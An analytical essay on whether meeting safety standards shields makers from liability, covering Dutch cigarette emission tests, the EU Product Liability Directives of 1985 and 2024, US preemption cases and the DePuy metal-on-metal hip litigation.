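The German account comes from a litigant, and the ministry's statement described a risk of higher pollutant levels without identifying anyone harmed. There is also a case against letting countries act alone. If each of 27 countries could add tests to a CE-marked floorboard, the mark would mean little, and some of those tests would exist to protect local firms. But that case depends on the common standard being corrected when it is wrong. When the Commission rejects an objection, tenants and schoolchildren live with whatever floors the standard permits.

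### The cigarette test that every brand passes

The Dutch dispute over filter cigarettes is about a test that does not resemble real use. EU law limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide, and requires them to be measured with methods from ISO, the international standards body. Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in fresh air, which dilutes the smoke. The holes stay open in the laboratory, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover most of them.

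In 2018 RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, used a different method with the holes covered. Every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands went well over the limits, according to the Rotterdam district court's judgment (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2022). Accounts differ on how far they exceeded them. DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) gives up to 26 times the norm for tar. Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026) gives a maximum intake more than fifteen times as high. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), by the anti-smoking campaigners behind the case, puts the average at two to three times. The larger figures are maximums, so the average is probably the better guide to an ordinary pack.

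A youth smoking prevention foundation and 14 other applicants asked the Dutch product safety regulator that summer to take the cigarettes off the market. The regulator refused because the law allowed only the ISO methods and the cigarettes passed them. The Rotterdam court found that only the foundation had a direct enough interest to pursue the dispute. That ruled out associations of lung doctors and cardiologists, a hospital, a federation of cancer patients' organisations and Amsterdam's city executive.

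In February 2022, in case C-160/20, the Court of Justice ruled that the ISO method was valid and binding on cigarette makers but could not be enforced against individuals, as Agence Europe's *Filter cigarettes, ISO method for determining maximum emission levels of harmful substances* reported. The EU had never published the ISO texts in its Official Journal. In November 2022 the Rotterdam court concluded that the foundation was not bound by them, and that a method ignoring blocked filter holes was inconsistent with the directive. The court gave the regulator six weeks to start enforcing the limits properly.

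The tobacco companies, the regulator, the ministry and the foundation all appealed, and the Dutch appeal tribunal sent new questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. In April 2026 the Court ruled that the public must have free access to standards of this kind, and that the EU must bear the cost. It also ruled that the foundation could not demand another method on the ground that the official ISO texts were unpublished, because it had seen them. *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), a press release from the Court, summarises both points.

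On 13 October 2026 the Dutch tribunal annulled the Rotterdam judgment. The ruling is final, according to *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* in Blik op nieuws. The regulator still measures smoke with the filter holes open, eight years after the foundation's request.

This is a harder position than the chipper operators were in. EU legislators wrote ISO's methods into the tobacco directive as the only permitted test. The methods are not harmonised standards, which a maker may choose to follow, so there is no citation to withdraw. The Commission can change the methods itself by adopting a further legal act in light of scientific developments. TabakNee reports that the Dutch regulator and health ministry both accept in principle that the current test is inadequate, but neither can replace it. In 2022 the Court of Justice explained that the EU uses a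 single method because cigarettes could not move freely if each country measured them differently.

Smoking would be dangerous under any of these tests, so we cannot learn from the case how much illness the ISO method has caused. But the case shows that a regulator can agree a test is wrong and still have to accept its results.

### Who carries the risk until the correction comes

While the standard remains cited, the people who use the product bear the physical risk. A careful maker may reduce that risk by doing more than the standard requires.

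After a standard is withdrawn, makers lose the presumption of conformity for new products. Some of the cost shifts to owners of existing products, who may have to pay for repairs or stop using them, as French employers did. Workers bear the remaining risk until the repairs are finished. None of these proceedings decided whether an injured person could recover money from anyone.

Faster withdrawal would also have drawbacks. For more than five years after the chipper decision, makers and inspectors had no cited standard for how to build a safe chipper. Each maker had to justify its own design, and some will have done so badly. The Commission can instead restrict a citation to the sound clauses, but only if someone can separate them from the unsound ones. In the chipper case, the Commission withdrew the whole citation.

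Article 11 may be difficult to use for AI. France could name two clauses and point to deaths, but EN 18286 covers only quality management, so an objector would have to show that it falls short there. If a certified provider followed every procedure and its software still wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants, the Commission could answer that the standard had served its purpose. Authorities would then have to proceed against the software itself, under the Act's separate rule for systems that comply but still present a risk. The applicants would bear the errors until the authorities acted.

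## Does meeting the standard protect the maker from paying compensation?

Meeting a standard helps a maker defend against a compensation claim but seldom defeats the claim. In Europe, an injured person can win against a maker that fully complied with a cited standard, because the court decides for itself whether the product was safe enough. American courts mostly reach the same result, but a federal safety rule can sometimes block the claim altogether.

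### Liability without fault

Europe's rules go back to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. This removes one difficulty with the certified cot in the first section, where everyone along the chain had done their job.

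Article 6 defines a defective product as one that is less safe than people are "entitled to expect". The court considers all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when it went into circulation. The test is what the public at large may expect. Parents expect a baby not to slip out between the bars of a cot, even if they do not know the standard's 70-millimetre figure. A court can treat that figure as evidence of what is reasonable, but the article does not make it decisive.

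A maker also cannot reduce its payment by blaming the committee, because under Article 8 its liability stays the same when someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage.

One part of the test does favour makers whose standard has become outdated. A product is not defective merely because a better one came out later. The maker of the lawnmower with the 87-millimetre gap could have used this rule against anyone who argued only that newer mowers had a 120-millimetre gap.

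### When the law itself caused the defect

Under the compliance defence in Article 7(d), a producer escapes liability by proving that the defect is due to the product's compliance with mandatory regulations issued by public authorities.

A harmonised standard does not fit this description, because its use is voluntary and a private body such as CEN writes it. The maker must also show that compliance caused the defect, which is the hardest part. A standard that allows gaps of up to 70 millimetres does not cause a cot to have gaps that wide, because the maker could have chosen 50. The defence works only when the law leaves no safe way to comply, as it would if a regulation obliged every maker to treat cot mattresses with one particular flame retardant that later proved toxic. Most safety rules set minimums, which makers can choose to exceed.

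The Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cited standards often become mandatory in practice because the alternatives are missing or expensive. A small firm might therefore argue in its defence that it had no real choice. I don't expect this argument to succeed in ordinary cases, since a firm that follows a standard can nearly always exceed it. The argument is stronger if the standard prescribes a specific feature that turns out to be the danger, and no notified body would have approved anything else.

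### What nobody could have known

When a standard omits a hazard, the maker can more naturally argue that one firm could not have discovered a danger that a committee of experienced engineers missed. Under the development risk defence in Article 7(e), a producer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

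The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain had written the defence into its Consumer Protection Act 1987 in its own words, which let a producer escape liability if a producer of similar goods might not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission objected that this turned liability without fault into ordinary negligence, because a firm could win by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

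The Commission lost because it had not pointed to any British judgment that misread the directive, and British courts had to interpret the Act in line with the directive anyway. But the Court of Justice also interpreted the defence in a way that is unfavourable to makers who rely on standards. It held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge anywhere, which the law presumes the producer was informed of, rather than on "the practices and safety standards in use in the industrial sector".

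The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal, whose work a European maker could hardly be expected to know. The Court left harder cases to national judges.

If a standards committee did not know about a hazard, that does not prove the hazard was undiscoverable, and one accessible paper may be enough to defeat the defence. Workers had already died by the time France objected to the wood chipper standard in 2012, so a chipper maker could hardly have claimed that the danger was unknown.

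The English High Court read the defence even more narrowly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could find the virus in a particular bag of blood. The judge held that the defence was unavailable because the blood service knew of the general risk. On this reading, a maker who knows that a product sometimes fails cannot rely on the defence just because nobody could have predicted which units would fail.

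### What changes on 9 December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market, or first go into service, after 8 December 2026. The text originally said after 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day under neither directive, because the old rules cover only products from before 9 December. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction in the EU's gazette, corrected the date in May. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so courts will apply both for years.

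| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Movable goods and electricity | Also software, including AI systems |
| Test of defect | Safety a person is entitled to expect | The same, or safety that the law requires |
| Presumption of defect | None | For example, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement |
| Compliance defence | Mandatory regulations of public authorities | Legal requirements |
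| Development risk defence | Knowledge when the product went into circulation | Also knowledge while the maker still controls the product |
| Damage to property | Private property, above 500 ECU | All but the product itself and purely professional property, with no threshold |
| Loss of data | Not mentioned | Covered, unless the data are used for work |
| National cap on total liability | Allowed, at 70 million ECU or more | Not allowed |

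Each country has to write the directive into national law, and until it does, the directive does not normally bind private firms there. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament. Someone hurt by a new product in a country that is late may have to use the old law, and perhaps sue the state for the difference in compensation.

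Under the new test, a product is defective if it falls short of the safety the law requires or the safety a person is entitled to expect. Meeting a cited standard helps show that a product provides the safety the law requires, because it creates a presumption of conformity, but it does not settle what safety people are entitled to expect.

The court must consider relevant product safety requirements, recalls and other action by the authorities. A withdrawn citation plausibly counts as such action. The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* adds that a recall or similar step does not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective.

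If a product is meant to prevent harm, the court must also consider whether it failed to do so. The fictional wristband in the first section may miss one fall in ten and still meet its standard. Its maker would have to persuade a judge that buyers should have expected it to miss that many.

Both defences remain available. The compliance defence now refers to "legal requirements" and no longer mentions public authorities, which makes it slightly easier for makers to argue that a cited standard amounts to law. The preamble is less favourable to makers, because under it compliance must have been "precisely the reason" for the defect.

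The development risk defence has become harder to use for products the maker can update. According to the notes to the German government's bill to apply the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a maker that keeps control of its product after the sale must keep following the science and fix defects as they become discoverable. A software firm therefore cannot rely on what was known at launch if it could still send updates when the harm occurred.

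### Who pays for the unknown

The development risk defence has always been a compromise. The Council of the European Communities wanted a fair apportionment of risk, and making a firm pay for a danger that no scientist could have found hardly seems fair. But the firm earned money from the product and can insure itself or raise its prices, while the injured person had no more warning than the firm and cannot pass the loss on.

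The 1985 directive let each state decide whether to allow the defence. A state could abolish it for every kind of product, provided it notified the Commission and waited. Article 18 of the new directive gives states less freedom. A state may keep its existing exceptions if it notifies them by 9 December 2026. New exceptions must cover specific categories of product, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary, and the state must normally wait six months before adopting one.

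Germany's bill keeps an exception for genetically modified organisms. The government argues that genetic engineering may cause damage nobody could foresee during development, and that injured people should still be able to claim compensation. That reasoning would apply equally to some AI systems. A state could try to add them as a category, but it would have to justify the choice.

The directive also limits which losses count. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data within the limits in the table. Workers can claim for injuries, so someone injured by a certified chipper could sue its maker. Their employer cannot claim for damaged equipment if the employer is a company or if the equipment was used only for work. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

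Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not entitle anyone to compensation under this directive. The European Parliament and Council leave these to other laws. Job applicants wrongly rejected by certified software would get nothing under the directive, however bad the standard was.

### Breaking a rule counts for more than keeping one

Under Article 10 of the new directive, if a claimant shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A maker that proves it met every requirement gets no matching presumption in its favour, and the court treats its compliance as one circumstance among many.

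There is good reason not to treat compliance as a complete defence. Safety requirements set a minimum, so although a firm that breaches them has failed at something the legislator thought essential, a firm that meets them may have done the least it could get away with. If compliance ruled out liability, injured people would also bear the cost of every mistake a standards committee made, and makers would have little reason to look for hazards the committee had missed.

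Makers can fairly object that they did what the authorities asked and still don't know whether they will have to pay compensation. Insurers will charge even careful firms for that uncertainty. I think the objection is strongest for small firms that lack the expertise to judge whether a standard is adequate. But someone has to bear the cost of the standards committee's mistake, and a maker can at least test its product.

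The asymmetry is smaller in practice than it looks. It applies only to mandatory requirements, so a cot with 90-millimetre gaps is not presumed defective just because it departs from a voluntary standard. The parents would have to show that it breached the essential requirement behind the standard. This is even harder for a cot that meets the standard because of the presumption of conformity, which helped GGP Italy win its lawnmower case. The new directive does not settle whether a civil court must apply that presumption, but a claimant's lawyer should be ready for it.

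Following a standard therefore makes the parents' easiest route to compensation harder, but they can still take the ordinary one by proving that the cot was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. These rules should help claimants most with process standards such as EN 18286, where the maker holds the evidence.

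### Approval by a public authority

A maker might hope for more protection when a public authority has approved its product. Volkswagen made a similar argument in the Court of Justice case *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (C-666/23, 2025).

Two German drivers bought second-hand diesel cars, for €49,950 and €32,000. Software in both cars reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cool weather, which raised nitrogen oxide emissions. In the more expensive car, this began when the temperature fell to 12°C, which is above Germany's annual average. The German court hearing the case considered the software an unlawful defeat device, a feature that weakens emission controls in normal driving. The cheaper car had received the software with an update that the Federal Office for Motor Vehicles had approved.

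The drivers claimed under ordinary German liability law, which requires fault. The law presumes that a car maker is at fault unless it proves that its mistake about the law was unavoidable. According to the referring court, Germany's highest civil court had suggested in 2023 that the maker could prove this just by showing that the office would have agreed with it if asked.

The Court of Justice rejected both versions. An approval indicates that a type of vehicle complies with the rules, but it does not necessarily mean that the authority examined the device and agreed it was lawful, since the maker may never have disclosed it. In any event, neither a real approval nor a hypothetical one can release the maker from compensating the buyer. Otherwise, buyers would lose their claim whenever the car matched the approved type, even if everyone agreed that the device was illegal.

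Compensation may still be modest. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025), national courts may deduct the benefit the buyer got from driving the car. They may also cap compensation at 15% of the purchase price, as long as the buyer still receives adequate compensation for the loss. For the cheaper car, the cap would be €4,800.

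This ruling offers only an analogy for cases where the standard itself was too lax. It did not concern the Product Liability Directive, nobody had been hurt, and the approval was wrong because the cars broke the law. The ruling would help someone injured by a product that a certifier should have failed. But when a cot meets an inadequate standard, its certificate is accurate. The analogy is that if a public authority's mistaken approval does not release the maker from paying compensation, there is even less reason for a private certificate to do so.

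### The United States: an industry cannot set its own test

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale caught them off New Jersey. Two of the barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Their owner pointed out that few tug companies supplied radios to their crews.

The federal appeals court in New York held the tugs responsible in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts have the final say on what safety requires. American lawyers still cite the case when a defendant says that it did what everyone in its industry does. A voluntary standard is a written version of industry practice, so a jury may consider it and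 still disagree with it.

Courts give more weight to standards that have the force of law, but complying with them does not make the maker immune. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on products liability (1998), a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court or jury should take that into account but can still find it defective. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes the restatements, which state courts are free to ignore, though many follow them. The difference between the effects of violation and compliance is greater than in Europe, where a maker that breaks a safety rule can try to rebut the presumption that its product is defective.

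The Institute's commentary allows exceptions. A judge may occasionally treat compliance as conclusive if the regulation is recent, addresses the design issue in dispute, and came out of a thorough and expert process. Compliance deserves little or no weight if firms misled the agency or withheld information from it. I find this more useful than a flat rule because it lets courts consider the quality of the standard.

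Some states give makers more protection. Since 2003, Texas has presumed that a maker is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard governing the risk that caused the harm. The claimant can defeat the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public.

### When federal law ends the claim

Preemption, the rule that federal law can displace state law, can protect a maker from paying compensation when compliance alone cannot. Most American product claims rest on state law, so a claimant whose state claim is preempted often has no other claim to bring.

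Congress seemed to rule out this protection for carmakers. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 contains a savings clause, which preserves claims that might otherwise be lost. Under it, meeting a federal safety standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", the judge-made law that governs most injury claims.

In 1992, Alexis Geier drove her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. She was wearing her seat belt but was badly hurt. She sued Honda for not fitting a driver's airbag. Honda had complied with the federal standard for 1987 cars, which required makers to put automatic protection, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, in only some of their cars.

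In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled against Geier by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion agreed that the savings clause preserved ordinary claims, but held that state law still gives way when it obstructs a federal objective. The Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen to phase in a mix of devices gradually, partly because it feared that the public would turn against airbags. A verdict that every such car needed an airbag would have defeated that plan.

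Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the majority had relied on inferences from regulatory history to bar a state claim. The worry is serious, because Geier lost even though Congress had written that compliance did not exempt a maker from liability.

The Court later narrowed this protection for makers in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). A passenger had died wearing a lap belt in a seat where the federal standard let the maker choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt. The Court let the claim go ahead because preserving that choice was not an important aim of the regulation. A minimum standard therefore usually doesn't block a claim, but a deliberate federal policy of giving makers a choice may. Medical devices have their own statute with different wording, which led to the *Lohr* and *Riegel* decisions.

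### One lawnmower, two legal systems

The standard for the fictional robot lawnmower from the first section requires the blades to stop when someone lifts the machine, but it contains nothing about fingers reaching under the housing. The maker follows every clause and starts selling the mower in January 2027. That summer, a four-year-old reaches under a running mower and loses two fingers. A competitor already sells a mower with a cheap skirt that would have kept her hand out.

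In Germany, assuming its new law is in force, the parents would probably win. They don't have to show that the maker was careless. The behaviour of children counts as foreseeable, and most people would expect a machine left to run unattended in a family garden to be safe near them. The compliance defence fails because nothing prevented the maker from adding a skirt. The development risk defence fails because everyone knows that blades cut fingers. The maker's own risk analysis should have found the hazard, and its file may be the parents' best evidence.

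In an American state that follows the Restatement, the parents would need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the mower not reasonably safe. The competitor's skirt provides most of the evidence they need. The maker can show the jury its certificate and argue that the committee's judgment was reasonable. The maker has a better chance than in Germany, but the claim would very likely reach the jury.

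Suppose instead that a regulator had considered the danger to hands and let makers choose between a skirt and a cheaper warning beeper, because it wanted to see which worked better, and that the maker chose the beeper. In the United States, if the regulator was a federal agency and the choice was central to its policy, *Geier* could end the case before a jury heard it. In Germany the maker could still have to compensate the child, because a rule that permits a beeper does not force makers to leave off the skirt.

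Suppose finally that the mower's navigation beam damaged the child's sight in a way that no accessible research had described. The maker would probably owe nothing in either country, because in Germany it could prove that the defect was undiscoverable, and in the United States the parents could not show that the risk was foreseeable. The cost would then fall on the family and on any health insurance or public benefits they had.

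## Who paid when medical devices passed their checks and still harmed patients?

Medical devices go through closer checks than lawnmowers or cots. Metal-on-metal hip implants passed those checks in Europe and the United States, but thousands of patients needed a second operation to replace them. Among patients with the same model, some received large sums from the maker and others received nothing. Unlike the PIP breast implants, whose maker secretly used a cheaper silicone, the hips matched their approved design, so the courts had to decide whether that design was safe enough.

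### Why surgeons wanted metal hips

In a total hip replacement, an artificial ball on a metal stem turns in an artificial cup. For decades the ball was usually metal and the cup's lining was plastic. The plastic shed particles as it wore, and the body's reaction to them could destroy the bone around the implant, typically after seven to ten years. Surgeons therefore put off operating on younger patients, who would probably outlive the implant.

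*Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018), an English High Court judgment on claims against the manufacturer DePuy, describes why metal-lined hip replacements seemed promising. Specialists who met in California in 1995 reported that metal-on-metal hips without design flaws typically wore up to 20 times less than plastic-lined ones. They noted that metal particles might be toxic, but thought metal-on-metal hips were worth developing. A metal lining could also be thinner, which left room for a larger ball that was less likely to slip out of the cup.

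DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, introduced its Pinnacle hip in Britain in 2002, with a metal lining as one of several options. It also sold a separate metal-on-metal design, the ASR. Surgeons, regulators and makers knew that the new hips had performed well in laboratory tests but that nobody could say how they would perform in patients.

### A walking machine in calf serum

A hip simulator presses the ball into the cup and rocks it to imitate walking. *Reduced polyethylene wear in dual mobility versus single mobility hip implants*, a study of plastic-lined hips, lists the settings in ISO 14242-1, the main international wear test. The load peaks twice in each step, at up to 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The joint bends 25 degrees one way and 18 the other, with smaller sideways and twisting movements, and the cup sits at the equivalent of 45 degrees in the body. The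 test runs in calf serum at body temperature for five million steps, which takes about two months without a pause at one step a second.

Every step in this simulator routine is the same, and the cup is always well positioned. Metal-on-metal hips wore very little under these conditions, but surgeons were removing some heavily worn ones from patients. *Effect of femoral head size on the wear of metal on metal* (Al-Hajjar, Fisher and colleagues, 2012) linked the heavy wear to cups that surgeons had set too steeply. However, tilting the cup in the simulator did not increase wear enough to match the removed hips. With ceramic hips, researchers had produced realistic wear by adding microseparation, in which the ball shifts slightly off-centre in the cup during each step. The ball then lands on the rim, and a narrow strip of material takes the load.

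A later simulator method let researchers vary the position of the parts. *An in vitro simulation model to assess the severity of edge loading* reports that the ball and cup separated more during walking, and wore more, when their centres were further apart.

ISO took until 2018, eight years after DePuy recalled the ASR, to add a fourth part to its wear-test standard, ISO 14242-4, for hips whose parts sit in positions that load the rim. The main walking test still uses a fixed rhythm and smooth, stylised movements. *Effects of Physiological Loading from Patient-Derived Activities of Daily Living* (2025) points out that people walk at different speeds, pause, and load the joint from different directions, so wear in patients often differs from wear in the laboratory.

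Better simulators would have caught only part of the problem, because they measure how much material wears off the joint. The patients in *Gee* complained of an immune reaction to that material, which damaged the soft tissue around the joint. Simulators run in calf serum and cannot reproduce such a reaction. The ISO test also sets no maximum for wear, so a maker could run it correctly and still have to decide how much metal was too much.

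### What the joint registries counted

National joint registries record hip operations and show how often surgeons have to replace some or all of an implant, which is called revision. Sweden's hip registry, the oldest, began in 1979, and its figures shaped what surgeons expected of any hip implant in 2002.

| Hip or benchmark | Period | Share revised |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for the best hips from NICE, which advises Britain's health service, until 2014 | 10 years | 10% |
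| Uncemented plastic-lined hip, as expected in 2002 | 10 years | About 15% |
| Pinnacle with metal lining, estimate from the registry for England and Wales | 10 years | 13.98% |
| NICE benchmark from 2014 | 10 years | 5% |
| ASR resurfacing, which caps the patient's own hip bone | 5 years | About 12% |
| ASR total hip | 5 years | About 13% |

Both ASR figures come from the same British registry, and DePuy gave them when it recalled the product in August 2010. The ASR had exceeded the ten-year benchmark in five years. The *Gee* case depended on the Pinnacle's record, which is much harder to interpret.

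### A stem that passed a harder test than the standard required

The first English judgment, the High Court's *Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd* (2016), concerned a broken steel stem in an ASR hip. Anthony Wilkes, a builder and plumber who weighed 123 kilograms, received the hip in January 2007. Three years later the stem snapped as he walked out of his kitchen. He also had signs of metal debris around the joint, but the trial dealt only with the fracture.

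The British standard required a stem to survive five million cycles at a load of up to 2.3 kilonewtons. DePuy had tested six stems at up to 3.3 kilonewtons, two of them for ten million cycles, and none broke. Wilkes's expert, an aerospace engineer by background, blamed a screw-like thread cut into the neck of the stem. The thread was useful only with ceramic balls, and Wilkes had a metal one. The expert calculated that the thread concentrated the stress in the steel, raising it to about 68% of the steel's breaking strength.

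Mr Justice Hickinbottom preferred DePuy's expert, who said that the body varies too much for such calculations. Gait, anatomy, weight and the surgeon's placement of the stem all change the load. If the safety margin had been as small as Wilkes's expert said, many more stems would have broken. DePuy had sold nearly 133,000 and received 26 complaints of fracture, six of them at the neck. Some patients and surgeons never report failures, but the true number would have to be many times higher to support Wilkes's expert. The replacement stem, made by a different company, also fractured in 2015, which makes an unusual load on Wilkes's left hip a more likely cause than a bad design.

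The judge asked whether the stem was as safe as people generally are entitled to expect, which is the test in the 1985 directive. He thought a court should weigh everything relevant, including a device's benefits and sometimes how easily the maker could have avoided the risk, which the judge in the 2001 hepatitis C case had largely excluded. Meeting a mandatory standard was evidence of safety, but only on "the matters to which those standards go". Regulatory approval could be stronger evidence. If experts had examined every aspect of a product with full information, a claimant would struggle to show that the public was entitled to more safety than the experts had accepted. He called such approval "powerful evidence", though never an automatic defence.

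It is not clear how closely anyone had examined the stem. In Hickinbottom's account, the notified body, BSI, reviewed a full design dossier before the product could carry the CE mark. But according to the *Gee* judgment, makers of devices in the stem's risk class at the time only had to keep a technical file, which BSI could audit whenever it chose. The dossier became compulsory when hips moved to the highest risk class in September 2007, eight months after Wilkes's operation. Hickinbottom mentioned the reclassification but said it made no difference to the case.

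Wilkes lost. The judge accepted that the load on his stem had exceeded both what it could withstand and what its test under the standard had covered. He put this down to a rare combination of factors that nobody could have predicted. DePuy's leaflet for surgeons had listed fatigue fracture as a risk and named excess weight as a factor. Wilkes apparently never heard of that risk, but the warning to his surgeon still counted against him.

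Critics found the outcomes of this approach hard to predict, which matters to a patient deciding whether a claim is worth the cost. *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017) argues that *Wilkes* gives little guidance on when a product should count as defective.

### No standard for the harm in question

The second case was far larger. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018), a press summary of the judgment, records 312 claimants, six lead claims and a four-month trial. Patients suing nearly every other maker of metal-on-metal hips were waiting for the outcome.

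The claimants argued first that the hip's tendency to shed metal, which makes some patients ill, was the defect. Mrs Justice Andrews rejected this. Every artificial hip sheds debris, and surgeons and regulators knew in 2002 that debris could cause harmful reactions. She said that on the claimants' reasoning, anyone who reacted badly could recover damages, and a known risk of normal use would become a defect merely because it occurred.

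The claimants argued alternatively that the metal-lined Pinnacle had an abnormal risk of early failure compared with hips available at the time. DePuy accepted this as a proper legal test but denied that the hip had such a risk. The Court of Justice of the EU had used a similar idea in *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers that were 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail. It held that every pacemaker in the group counted as defective, so nobody had to prove that a particular one was faulty.

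Complying with standards did little to help DePuy's defence. The Pinnacle met every relevant British and European safety standard, but none of them set an acceptable failure rate over ten years or addressed damage to soft tissue. The judge said they could not have done so, because nobody knew how to specify a hip in a way that would directly affect the rate of these reactions. She compared the case to one in which a toy passes every toxicity test but a child chokes on one of its parts. This is the most useful part of the judgment for anyone hurt by a product whose standard omits a hazard.

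The patients lost anyway, because they had to prove that their hips failed more often and the statistics were not good enough to show it. The registry estimate of the Pinnacle's failure rate was 13.98%, below the roughly 15% that people expected in 2002 for the hips it was meant to improve on. The claimants said comparable plastic-lined hips had turned out to fail far less often, which made the Pinnacle three to five times riskier. Andrews replied that the later figures for those hips included ones made with tougher plastics, which were not on sale in 2002.

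She also doubted the 13.98%, because the registry counts revision operations, and fear may have led to some of them. The British regulator issued guidance on all metal-on-metal hips in April 2010, and newspapers wrote about "toxic hip implants". Some surgeons then investigated patients whose blood metal levels were below the regulator's threshold. The claimants' orthopaedic expert had a policy that amounted to "if in doubt, revise". The psychologists for both sides agreed that the coverage had probably increased revisions, but could not say by how much. The court found no adverse reaction to metal in four of the six lead claims.

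Nobody could measure the distortion, and this uncertainty counted against the patients because they had the burden of proof. Some of the extra operations must have been needless, but others will have caught real damage early, which was the purpose of the guidance. Under the judge's approach, a new implant is hard to challenge until ten years of data exist, and by then publicity about its failures may have distorted the data.

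Andrews also refused to count NICE's stricter benchmark of 2014. She said a product that met the target of its day does not become defective when the target, or a safety standard, is later tightened because regulators have learned more. This protects makers from hindsight. But she judged every claimant's hip by the expectations of 2002, when the Pinnacle entered the market. The Act refers to the time when the producer supplied the product, which could also be read to mean that a hip sold in 2009 should be judged by the expectations of 2009, when surgeons were already publishing reports of these reactions.

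The maker paid nothing, and the court did not have to consider the development risk defence. The patients bore the pain and the loss of earnings themselves, and where the National Health Service did the second operation, taxpayers paid for it.

### The same hips in American courts

In November 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle American claims over the ASR hip implant. Seewer and Perrone (2013), in *J&J to pay $2.5B to settle hip replacement lawsuits*, reported that the deal involved about 8,000 patients and a typical payment of roughly $250,000. DePuy (2013) announced that the deal was for eligible patients who had already had surgery to replace the ASR. It did not cover patients whose implant had not yet failed or did not yet hurt enough to justify an operation.

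The ASR's registry figures were so poor that a settlement was always likely. The Pinnacle is the better comparison because its maker won in London. In 2016 a Texas jury awarded five Pinnacle patients about $500 million, most of it to punish the companies, and the judge then reduced the award. The Rheumatologist reported both the reduction and a later verdict of about $1 billion over Johnson & Johnson hips. Neither verdict shows what patients received. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the first award and ordered a new trial, largely because of the conduct of the patients' lawyer. In 2019 the press reported that Johnson & Johnson would pay about $1 billion to settle around 6,000 Pinnacle claims, most of those remaining.

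The states also sued. According to the DC Office of the Attorney General, the companies knew of problems with the metal-lined Pinnacle as early as 2009 but kept selling it until 2013. They paid the states $120 million over their marketing of the two hip implants, including about $1.3 million to the District of Columbia, and agreed to base future claims on scientific evidence. The money went to governments, so it did not compensate patients for second operations.

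A settlement does not establish that a product was defective, because companies also settle to avoid the cost of thousands of trials and the risk of another very large verdict. English patients had no such leverage, because English judges decide these cases without a jury and rarely award punitive damages.

### Two ways past the regulator

American patients could sue over the ASR total hip and the metal-lined Pinnacle because both had reached the market without premarket approval, a review in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence that a device is safe and effective. Under a 1976 law, the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, are supposed to get this review. Congress passed the law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had caused serious infections and several deaths. So that older products do not keep a monopoly, the law lets a device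 skip the review if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale in 1976. Both hips reached the market this way.

Federal law bars states from imposing any requirement on a medical device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Device makers argued that this blocked injury claims, because a jury that finds a design unsafe in effect requires a different design.

The US Supreme Court rejected that argument for devices on the equivalence route in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker that failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. In 1982 the FDA had found the lead equivalent to older ones, and its letter warned the manufacturer, Medtronic, not to present this finding as official approval.

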